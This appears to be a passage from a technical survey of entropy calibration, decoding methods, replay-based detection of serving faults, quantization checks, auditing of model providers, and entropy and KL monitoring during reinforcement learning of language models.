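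2. Mixing a tiny share of random text into the model's distribution keeps every output's surprisal below T ln M + ln(1/ε). The mixing also adds a little KL divergence, which accounts for the extra 1 in T + 1.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between two distributions. The limit is the largest possible value times the square root of twice the KL divergence. Applying this to surprisal and dividing by T gives the bound.

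Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, shorten the bound to ε + √(εt) for the entropy at step t. This shows how the limit grows with length, but it omits the factor ln M, which is 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000. The original bound also covers the average over all T tokens, not the entropy at a single step. With ε = 0.0001 nats, the two versions give very different figures:

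| Length | Short version | Original bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.14 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.46 bits | 7.4 bits |

The short version should not serve as an alarm threshold, because drift larger than 0.46 bits at 1,000 tokens would not contradict the theorem. The original bound is too loose to be a threshold either. Once 2ε(T + 1) reaches 1, the bound exceeds 16.6 bits, the largest entropy the vocabulary allows, and so rules nothing out. This happens at about 5,000 tokens if ε is 0.0001 and at 49 tokens if ε is 0.01. Real values of ε are probably higher than 0.01, since even two small models that differ only in their random starting point diverge by about 0.1 bits per byte.

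Braverman and colleagues give an example in which the drift is that severe. A model writes perfect text, but at each of T steps it has a probability of 1/T of switching permanently to random tokens. With T = 1,000, this raises its log loss by at most 0.0014 bits per token, too little to show up in most evaluations. Yet 63 percent of its outputs have switched by the last token. If normal text has an entropy of 3 bits per token, the average entropy over all outputs and positions is about 8 bits.

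### Derailment by rare tokens

Cao and colleagues built a simple model of how such a switch could happen. Language contains a huge number of rare words and phrases, many of which appear only once or twice in a language model's training data. When the language model samples one of these, it has had few examples of what follows, so its next predictions are poor.

In the simple version, the model counts m training tokens and then generates by drawing tokens in proportion to their counts. If it draws one that appeared only once in training, it derails, and its entropy is C bits higher for the rest of the output. With a probability q of derailing at each step, the average entropy at step t is

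H_t = H_0 + C [1 − (1 − q)^t]

While few outputs have derailed, average entropy rises almost linearly, by about qC per token. For q = 1/2,000 and C = 5 bits, about 5 percent of outputs have derailed by token 100 and average entropy has risen by 0.24 bits. By token 1,000, 39 percent have derailed and average entropy has risen by 2 bits.

In this model, each output's entropy jumps by 5 bits or not at all, and the curve is smooth only because it averages outputs that jump at different points. The median output at token 1,000 still has normal entropy. Plotting the median and upper percentiles as well as the mean therefore helps distinguish a few derailed outputs from a slight drift in all of them. The mean can also look normal when two failures cancel. If half the outputs loop at 0 bits and the other half drift to 6, the average matches a human log loss of 3 bits.

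The probability q is the share of training tokens that appeared exactly once. If a million training tokens include 5,000 such tokens, q is 0.5 percent. How fast this share shrinks with more data depends on how common rare tokens are. Cao and colleagues assume a power law, in which the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. For a very large vocabulary, the expected share is then proportional to

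m^(1/α − 1)

At α = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the derailment rate by about half. As α approaches 1, a value typical of English words, the exponent approaches zero and more data hardly helps, because a larger training set keeps adding new words that appear only once.

Real models don't draw tokens from a table of counts, and they can sometimes recover from an odd word. Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and facts follow a similar power law, so even a very large model will have seen many of them only once. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a surprising token raises entropy at the next position. This supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the rise persists, as it must for derailment to occur.

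### Larger models drift almost as much

To test the prediction, Cao and colleagues measured calibration error in four families of base models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories from WritingPrompts and programming solutions from CodeContests. Each model continued 5,000 examples per dataset, starting from 128 tokens of human text and generating up to 1,024 more.

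In all four families, log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with position, while entropy on the models' own outputs kept rising above it. Cao and colleagues then modeled calibration error as proportional to model size raised to a power, and fitted that power, called the scaling exponent. An exponent of zero means larger models are no better calibrated than smaller ones.

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
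|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In the newer model families, a tenfold increase in size cuts the error by about 26 percent for text and 55 percent for code. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers used cleaner, less varied data at the end of training, but only Pythia's training details are public.

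The agreement with the theory is encouraging but rests on little evidence. The two text datasets have similar values of α, so the main comparison is between text and code, which differ in many other ways. The theory concerns the amount of training data, while the experiment varied model size. The formula holds only for α above 1, so applying it to WikiText is an extrapolation. No output was longer than 1,024 tokens, and the newest models are from 2024.

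Cao and colleagues generated text with unrounded weights but computed log probabilities with weights rounded to 4 bits. The text and the scores therefore came from slightly different distributions, and the KL divergence between them could also account for some of the measured gap.

They also sorted excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations into 32 groups by entropy and printed three from each of the lowest, middle and highest groups. The lowest three, at 0.1 to 1.2 bits per token, included a numbered list of storms and passages that read like copied encyclopedia entries. The middle three, at 3.6 to 3.7 bits, were fluent, but one still contradicted itself, describing a game show that started on August 13 and had a showcase "the following evening on August 19". The highest three, at 7.1 to 11 bits, ranged from word salad to broken fragments of web code. MAUVE, a separate score of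 similarity to human text, was also worst at the lowest and highest entropies.

### What truncation repairs and what it costs

Truncation removes the improbable tokens that cause derailment. In the example with q = 1/2,000, truncation that blocked 90% of derailments would cut the rise in entropy at token 1,000 from 2 bits to 0.24 bits. Cao and colleagues see the lack of improvement with size as one reason developers still truncate large models about as much as small ones.

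Truncation reduces diversity, which Cao and colleagues measure by log loss on human text. A model with low log loss gives reasonable probability to everything that people write. Truncation gives some of that text zero probability, which makes the log loss infinite. If the model's probabilities are correct and top-p sampling removes exactly 5 percent of the probability at every position, the model can still produce only 0.6 percent of human passages of 100 tokens.

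Lowering the temperature raises log loss by a finite amount, which Cao and colleagues measured. If the toy distribution is exactly right, sampling at t = 0.5 lowers entropy to 1.19 bits but raises log loss from 1.75 to 1.96 bits, because people still use the tokens that the model now makes less likely. In their experiments, temperatures of 0.8 to 0.95 also lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for models of different sizes.

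Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and the largest Qwen2.5 models ended up with too little entropy instead of too much. This explains how a family of models that drifts in its base form can write long, coherent answers after tuning. But Llama 3's calibration error appeared to rise after tuning, and Cao and colleagues suspect the cause was a problem with how their code tokenized text.

Truncation and low temperature can also push entropy too low. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that sampling at a low temperature makes entropy fall as the output grows, even in a base model. This fits their finding about surprising tokens, because low-temperature sampling keeps choosing unsurprising ones, which lowers entropy at later positions. The same base model's entropy can therefore rise at one temperature and fall at another, so an entropy curve is hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

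*Mirostat* (2020) describes the same two outcomes in long texts under top-k and top-p sampling, calling repetition the "boredom trap" and incoherence the "confusion trap". It proposes adjusting the truncation during generation to keep surprisal near a chosen target. The surprisal of the sampled tokens is then a poor measure of drift, because the software holds it steady. An engineer using such a method should monitor the entropy before truncation and how much truncation is needed to stay near the target.

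### Calibration without the cost

Braverman and colleagues proved that a model can in principle be calibrated, so that its outputs have the same average surprisal as human text, without increasing its log loss. They raise the probability of every complete output to the power 1 + α, where α is adjustable, and rescale the results to add up to one. Ordinary temperature instead adjusts one prediction at a time. As α changes, log loss changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the average surprisal of human text and that of the model's outputs. This rate is zero at the α with the lowest log loss, so the two averages are equal there. The log loss at that α can't be higher than the original model's, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

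The method is impractical because rescaling requires a sum over every possible output. Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a forecast. Let F(x) be the total entropy, in nats, to expect in the rest of the output if the software picks token x. The adjusted probability is

new q(x) ∝ q(x)^(1 + α) × exp[−α F(x)]

For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their expected future entropies are 100 and 110 nats. With α = 0.05, the second token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.28, mostly because its expected future entropy is higher. An improbable token with low expected future entropy loses much less probability than it would under truncation.

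Their algorithm starts at the last position, where there is no future entropy, and chooses the α that minimizes log loss. It then trains a predictor of the entropy that remains after each possible token, moves back one position and repeats. If the predictors' average error is at most δ nats, the calibration error per token is at most about 2δ, and log loss is no higher than before.

The proof assumes that such accurate predictors can be trained. If 1,000 tokens remain at 2.5 nats each, the total is 2,500 nats, and a predictor that is off by only 1 nat still allows a calibration error of 2 nats per token. The algorithm also needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token, which comes to 100 million predictors for 1,000 positions and 100,000 tokens. Cao and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and present it only as evidence that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

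Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, implemented the idea in a sampler called EPIC. It estimates future entropy only four tokens ahead, and only for the few candidates that could still be sampled. The entropy of its outputs closely followed the reference log loss, whereas the truncation methods top-k, top-p and min-p failed to match it even after tuning.

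A language model acting as judge preferred EPIC's stories to min-p's in 58 percent of comparisons, compared with 54 percent for top-k and 51 percent for top-p. On a sample of school mathematics problems, EPIC solved 85.4 percent and greedy decoding solved 79.3 percent. Every score in that test is a multiple of 1/82, so the sample may have had only 82 problems, in which case EPIC solved five more than greedy decoding.

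EPIC uses a single α for a whole task. A positive value favours tokens that lead to low entropy, and a negative value favours tokens that lead to high entropy. EPIC can correct average entropy that is too high or too low, but it can't raise the entropy of looping outputs and lower the entropy of drifting outputs at the same time.

### When human text is the wrong reference

For a chat model, a calibration error measured against human text may not be a fault. If a hundred people were asked to explain photosynthesis, their answers would have different openings, lengths and mistakes. Developers tune a chat model to give a clear answer in a consistent style, so its entropy should be lower than its log loss on those hundred answers. A negative calibration error then shows that the tuning worked.

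Asvin G. and Lindsey found that tuned models' predictions had lower entropy on their own outputs than on those of other models, and that the effect was much weaker in a base model. Part of the gap between a chat model's two curves therefore comes from the source of the prefix, even if both texts are equally good.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. It estimates entropy per word from the text alone, without model probabilities, and finds lower values for two groups of models than for a corpus of American English. The study is small and describes its result as preliminary, and such estimates are unreliable for short samples.

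Human text remains a good reference for base models, and for models meant to imitate human writing, provided the software samples from the full distribution. For a model tuned only on example answers, those examples are a closer reference, because ordinary training brings the model's entropy close to its log loss on the training data. Ahmed and Singh suggest a larger model's outputs on the same task as another option.

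For most chat and reasoning models, the practical reference is a set of the model's own healthy outputs. An engineer can plot the entropy of these outputs by position and check whether a new output falls outside their range. This method avoids counting the effects of tuning as drift, but it can't detect a drift that all the outputs share. If the shared drift appeared with an update, running an older version of the model on the same prompts can reveal it.

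Differences in output length can distort either comparison. If short answers have low entropy and finish by token 200, the average entropy after that point comes only from the longer ones and may jump even though entropy hasn't changed within any output. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) measures, separately for each prompt, the correlation between an output's length and its entropy per token, so that differences between prompts don't affect it. A strong correlation would be a reason to compare only outputs of similar length.

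If an interface returns no probabilities, repeated sequences in the text offer a rougher check. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) measures how an entropy based on these repetitions grows. The growth was stable across collections of human writing but differed in text from GPT models, and the difference changed with model size. The study covers only GPT models and doesn't explain why the growth differs.

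Comparing parts of the same output can also help, because it needs no outside text. *Lost in Stories* (2026) looked for contradictions in long stories written by language models. Passages containing errors had 12 percent higher entropy than the whole text for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and 19 percent higher for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In a story averaging 1 bit per token, the rise is only 0.12 to 0.19 bits, which a legitimate change of scene could also produce. An engineer could use such a rise to choose which passages to reread first, but not to conclude that a passage is wrong.

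## Finding serving faults by comparison with a reference copy

Incoherent text can come from the model itself or from a fault in the software that runs it. To find out which, an engineer can feed the recorded tokens to a second copy of the model, running on software known to work, and compare the two copies' probabilities. This procedure, called replay, can also reveal faults that leave the text looking normal.

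### How replay works

1. Take the exact prompt tokens, output tokens and sampling settings from the log.
2. Feed the whole sequence to the reference copy in one pass. The copy generates nothing and only predicts the next token at each position.
3. At each position, compute the KL divergence from the served distribution to the reference distribution. If the log holds only the chosen token's probability, average the log ratios instead, as in the plain estimator.
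4. Compare the result with the divergence between two copies that both work correctly.

Reading existing text is cheap. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put its throughput at three to five times that of generating text.

Generating the answer again and comparing the texts works badly, even with greedy decoding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model gave 80 different outputs to the same input in 1,000 greedy runs. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that repeated runs mostly agree on the next token until the first mismatch, after which the prefixes differ and the texts separate. In a replay, both copies read the same prefix at every position, so one mismatch can't cause the next.

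### How much two correct copies differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 if the small numbers are added first. The programs that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. Two correct copies therefore have a small KL divergence between them, so the divergence found by replay is above zero even when there is no fault.

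*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) measured this floor for Qwen3-8B on sequences of 768 tokens. When the order of additions differed, the divergence was 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence, or less than 0.002 bits per token. Runs that reused the same kernels matched bit for bit.

Researchers disagree about the role of batch size. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who say varying batch sizes are the main reason repeated requests get different answers. Lu and Ni found that batch size barely mattered. In their test, 99.3 percent of token log probabilities agreed between runs with 8 and 256 concurrent sequences. But those runs used the same kernels, so batch size may matter mainly when it changes which kernels run. Kernels that always add numbers in the same order remove the variation, but they cut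 throughput to 55 percent of normal in Lu and Ni's serving test.

Rounding rarely changes a greedy token unless two candidates are almost tied. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts, first one at a time and then in batches of 50. The largest change in any logit averaged 0.28, and the most probable token changed on 1 percent of prompts. If no logit moves by more than 0.28, a token whose logit leads by more than 0.56 (making it about 1.75 times as probable as the runner-up) must stay ahead. A greedy output therefore deserves investigation if it departs from the reference where one token is ten times as probable as any other.

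The floor also depends on the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave the served copy and the reference copy the same random seed, the number that determines a sampler's random draws, and counted how often both chose the same token. The reference ran in vLLM on H200 GPUs.

| Served copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
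| 8-bit attention cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The attention cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Storing them in 8 bits saves memory but loses precision. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, using an 8-bit cache caused fewer mismatches than switching to Hugging Face's software. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and a rounding error can change which parts a token goes through. Lu and Ni found that 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the same model disagreed on 12 percent of these routing decisions.

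An engineer should therefore measure the floor for the model being checked by replaying outputs from every hardware and software combination that counts as correct. Karvonen and colleagues pool the scores from these replays and flag only results outside their range. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the main pool for Qwen3-30B-A3B because including them would have hidden real faults. Wu and Xu recommend separate limits for different kinds of prompts, since an acceptable average can hide large changes where the model is nearly undecided between tokens.

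At such small values, the KL calculation can fail. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested PyTorch's formula for a simple family of distributions in 16-bit arithmetic. When the true divergence was below about 0.0004 nats, the formula returned zero or a negative number. For PyTorch's general KL function, 64-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of its own errors but can't restore digits already lost from the stored probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the divergence directly from the logits.

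### Faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical answers. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization had introduced a bug, and kernels produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after announcing an investigation.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that were much harder to find. They overlapped in August and September 2025 and affected several Claude models.

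| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
| Wrong tokens given high probability | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Most probable token dropped | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

Some requests went by mistake to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

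A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

Claude's software computed probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped before sampling. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for when the temperature was zero. In August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the top k tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could disappear when engineers turned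 on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

The company's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token doesn't always lead to a wrong final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports look like random variation.

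### Which test would catch which fault

Anthropic published no token probabilities from these incidents, so matching the faults to tests is a matter of inference from how each one worked.

Suppose the software records the toy distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) and the sampler then drops the most likely token. The sampled tokens have an average surprisal of 2.5 bits under the recorded probabilities, which is 0.75 bits above the entropy of 1.75 bits. This excess reaches three standard deviations after about 11 tokens. If the sampler drops the most likely token at only 1 percent of positions, the test needs about 110,000 tokens, which an engineer would have to collect from many outputs.

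Counting how often the sampler chooses a token other than the top one is more sensitive where the model is nearly certain. Over 1,000 positions where the top token has a probability of 0.997, a healthy sampler should choose another token about three times. A sampler that wrongly drops the top token at 1 percent of positions would do so about 13 times.

A replay that compares only raw distributions would miss this fault, because the model computed them correctly. If the software records probabilities after the drop, the log contains (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the tokens follow that distribution, and the excess surprisal averages zero. Only a comparison with the reference's sampling distribution would then reveal the fault, with a KL divergence of 1 bit.

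Corrupted probabilities pass the excess-surprisal test if the software both records them and samples from them. Suppose a Thai character should have a probability of one in a million, but the fault raises it to 0.2 and shrinks the others in proportion. The character's surprisal is 2.3 bits in the served log and about 20 bits under the reference. At that position, the KL divergence is 3.3 bits from the served distribution to the reference, but only 0.3 bits in the other direction.

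If the fault occurs once in 1,000 tokens, it adds 0.003 bits to the average divergence per token, which is close to the floor. The engineer should therefore look at the largest values as well as the mean. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that chose at random between the two most probable tokens 1 percent of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging their mismatch scores did not reveal the bug. When they set all but the most extreme 0.01 percent of scores to zero, they could detect it perfectly from 10,000 tokens.

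| Fault | Excess surprisal | KL divergence on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Top token dropped after recording | Rises | Raw distributions stay at the floor |
| Top token dropped before recording | Averages zero | Sampling distributions diverge |
| Corrupted probabilities recorded and sampled | Averages zero | Rises at affected positions |
| Request sent to the wrong server | Averages zero | Rises if that server computes different probabilities |

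To find misrouted requests, the engineer should group results by server, since a fault in 0.8 percent of requests would barely change the overall average. The reference should also run on different hardware or software, or it may have the same bug. Anthropic's faulty top-k code, for example, gave correct results on ordinary processors. That bug was intermittent, so rerunning a request might not have reproduced it, but probabilities stored at the time would still have shown the error.

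### Checking quantized models

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and speed up generation. Engineers who quantize a model knowingly change its probabilities, so they have to decide how much divergence is acceptable. Lu and Ni compared versions of Mistral-7B-v0.3 with the original over 256-token outputs. In LAMBADA, the accuracy test in the table, a model predicts the last word of a passage.

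| Weights | KL divergence, nats per output | Bits per token | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | – | 74.8% |
| 8-bit integer | 0.127 | 0.0007 | 75.0% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.473 | 0.003 | Not reported |
| Mixed, 6.55 bits on average | 3.58 | 0.020 | 74.6% |
| 4-bit integer | 12.1 | 0.068 | 73.2% |

KL divergence was about 95 times as high for the 4-bit integer version as for the 8-bit version, while accuracy was less than two points lower. Lu and Ni computed these divergences in 32-bit arithmetic. The smallest is below the floor they found for Qwen3-8B in 16-bit arithmetic, so a comparison between two ordinary servers might not detect 8-bit quantization.

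Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel. If 30 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and another 30 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 6 percent of answers changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts these changes, which it calls "flips", and finds that they correlate well with KL divergence. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) counts the gains and losses separately, which KL divergence can't do because it measures how far the model has moved from the original, not whether its answers got better.

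*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out that KL divergence is sensitive to the near-zero probabilities common in models with very low bit widths. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 in the original model to 10⁻¹⁰ in the low-bit copy, that change adds 0.023 bits to the divergence from the original, even though the original would choose the token only about once in 1,000 draws.

Lu and Ni also tried to predict the divergence from the original model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the weights affect its output. On Mistral, the measured values were 1.03 to 1.12 times the predictions. On a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B, the divergence was about five times what a simpler form of the method predicted. Most of it came from one weight matrix, which gave 196 nats per output when quantized alone, compared with 27 for all the others together. A prediction can help an engineer choose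 a format, but the engineer still needs to measure the finished model.

### Testing a served model from its text

Customers who use a model through another company's interface often see only text, and the company may be running a smaller or more heavily quantized model than it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from the interface and one from a trusted copy. The test measures how much more answers differ between the samples than within them, for example by counting the positions where tokens don't match. It then shuffles the answers between the samples many times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

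This design detects quantization poorly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for smaller models its power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was always below 0.2 and usually near 0.05. Random guessing would also have a power of 0.05 if the test allowed 5 percent false alarms. Honest copies on different serving software could also differ enough to cause a false alarm.

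A company may also substitute another model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses prompts that restrict answers to a small set of symbols, and counts suspicious answers instead of averaging a score. The number of separate requests matters more than the length of each answer. If 10 percent of requests go to a substitute, 29 requests have a 95 percent chance of reaching it at least once. At 0.8 percent, the initial rate of Anthropic's routing error, it takes about 370 requests to have the same chance. Those requests would also have to come from different users, because follow-up requests tended to return to the same server.

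*API-TAIL* (2026) scores the returned text with a local copy of the model. It detected 10 percent substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents in API charges. It also met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints, though 26 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

If the model's weights are public and the interface accepts a seed, Karvonen and colleagues' method needs far less text than a comparison of samples. It adds up how far each served token falls short of the one the reference would have drawn with the same seed. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and an 8-bit attention cache typically within 1,000 to 5,000. Without a seed, the engineer can use the text's average surprisal under the reference, but this takes roughly five to ten times as many samples for faults such as quantization. A dishonest company could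 also adjust the temperature until the average looked right.

Greedy decoding needs no seed, so Karvonen and colleagues used it to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and replayed about 500,000 tokens of its answers. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's to an 8-bit version, both consistent with what the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with a different system message, which probably explains much of their divergence. Because the reference was given a different prefix, the scores alone couldn't show whether either company was running a degraded model.

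## Reading entropy and KL divergence during reinforcement learning

A gap between two copies of a model affects only the text when the model is being served, but in reinforcement learning the same kind of gap can damage the model itself, because the model learns from its own outputs. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a program or another model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training software then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of tokens from answers with a positive advantage and lower it for tokens from answers with a negative one. This cycle repeats with the updated model for hundreds or thousands of steps. GRPO, the method used in most of the studies below, also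 divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Engineers watch three curves during training, and they are easy to confuse:

- The entropy of the model's predictions on its own answers usually falls.
- The KL divergence from the starting model compares the current model with a frozen copy from before training. It starts at zero and rises as the model learns.
- The training-inference mismatch is the KL divergence between the program that generates the answers and the program that computes the updates. Both programs hold the same weights, so this curve should stay near the small floor caused by rounding.

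### Why entropy falls

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the entropy curve in the usual way, as the average entropy per token in each answer, averaged over answers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can come from a program that checks a mathematical result, for example.) *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the curve over whole answers, and the two versions can move in opposite directions. If answers grow from 1,000 tokens at 0.5 bits each to 4,000 tokens at 0.2 bits each, the entropy per token falls by 60 percent, but the total rises from 500 to 800 bits.

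Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens it rewards. If the update raises each token's logit by a small step η times the token's advantage A, the change in entropy, in nats, is approximately

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov[ln q(v), A(v)]

The covariance is positive when the tokens with high advantages are the ones the model already gives high probability. *RiskPO* (2025) states that a positive correlation between advantage and log probability lowers entropy, and a negative one raises it.

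An update that makes the correct token more likely can lower or raise entropy, as the toy distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) shows. If the first token is correct and the update raises its logit by 1 relative to the others, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.24 bits. If the fourth token is correct, the same increase raises its probability from 0.125 to 0.28 and entropy rises from 1.75 to 1.85 bits. A model that already does fairly well is mostly rewarded for high-probability tokens, so its entropy tends to fall.

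The formula explains the direction better than the size. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured both sides of the formula during training and found that they were only weakly correlated. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses a different optimizer.

A fall in entropy becomes a collapse when it removes the alternatives the model needs to keep learning. If a token has a probability of 0.997, all eight samples in a group will contain it about 98 percent of the time. When all the answers in a group are the same, they get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

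Several methods counter this process. GRPO normally stops rewarding a token once its probability has changed by a set factor since the answers were generated. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its gradient disappears. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise faster. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens and makes it stronger where the covariance is high.

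Too much entropy is also a failure. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses the term "entropy explosion" for predictions that become so random that noise outweighs the learning signal. The paper finds that Clip-Higher prevents collapse but not a later stall in performance, so an engineer who has stopped entropy from falling still needs to watch for it rising.

### Useful sharpening and lost diversity

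Training is meant to reduce entropy somewhat. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 4,000 possible answers to a problem, and 1,000 of them are correct. Training could remove only the 3,000 wrong answers, or it could also remove all but one of the correct ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy of the answer, bits | KL divergence from the start, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 12 | 0 |
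| Keeps all correct answers | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| Keeps one correct answer | 100% | 0 | 12 |

All of the accuracy gain comes from losing the first 2 bits of entropy. Losing the other 10 bits doesn't improve accuracy, and it leaves the model with only one method to adapt when a harder problem needs a different one. In general, a model that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log₂(1/s) bits from the original model, where s is the original success rate.

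Many recipes subtract a multiple β of the KL divergence from the score to discourage the second kind of loss. The distribution that maximizes the result is

p(y) ∝ q(y) exp[score(y)/β]

Here q is the starting model. All correct answers have the same score, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their proportions. With β = 0.5, a 25 percent success rate rises to 71 percent. Real training only approximates this solution and can still lose diversity.

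KL divergence from the starting model is a poor sign of collapse on its own. As in the four-token example, KL in this direction rises only slightly when the model collapses onto something the starting model already favours. It may also be very large with no change in entropy, for example when a model learns to answer in another language.

To tell the two kinds of loss apart, an engineer can sample, say, 16 answers to each problem in a fixed test set. Useful sharpening raises the share of correct answers without reducing the number of problems that the model solves at least once. If that number falls while average accuracy rises, the model has lost methods that used to work.

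### Same weights, different probabilities

Large training systems generate answers with a fast program such as vLLM and compute updates with a separate one. The two programs use different kernels, which round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The program generating the text wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the training program computed nearly the same probabilities for most of the tokens. But in place of "that", the training program's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 0.56. In training runs with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log probability between the two programs was small, but the largest in a batch could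 be near 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

This gap makes the updates off-policy, which means that they use answers from a different distribution than the one they are supposed to improve. Let μ be the generating program's distribution and π the training program's:

intended update = average of score(y) × ∇ ln π(y), with y drawn from π

actual update = average of score(y) × ∇ ln π(y), with y drawn from μ

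Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by k = π/μ, the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. This ratio can become very large when μ is tiny, so most systems cap it, a method called truncated importance sampling.

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines where the gap arises. In an ordinary model, the differences between the training and inference programs' logits stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding. In mixture-of-experts models, a few differences were much larger. These became more common as the two programs sent the same token to different experts at more layers.

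They also found that the gap is simplest to describe in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. If ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token, and p is the training program's probability, then

k = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

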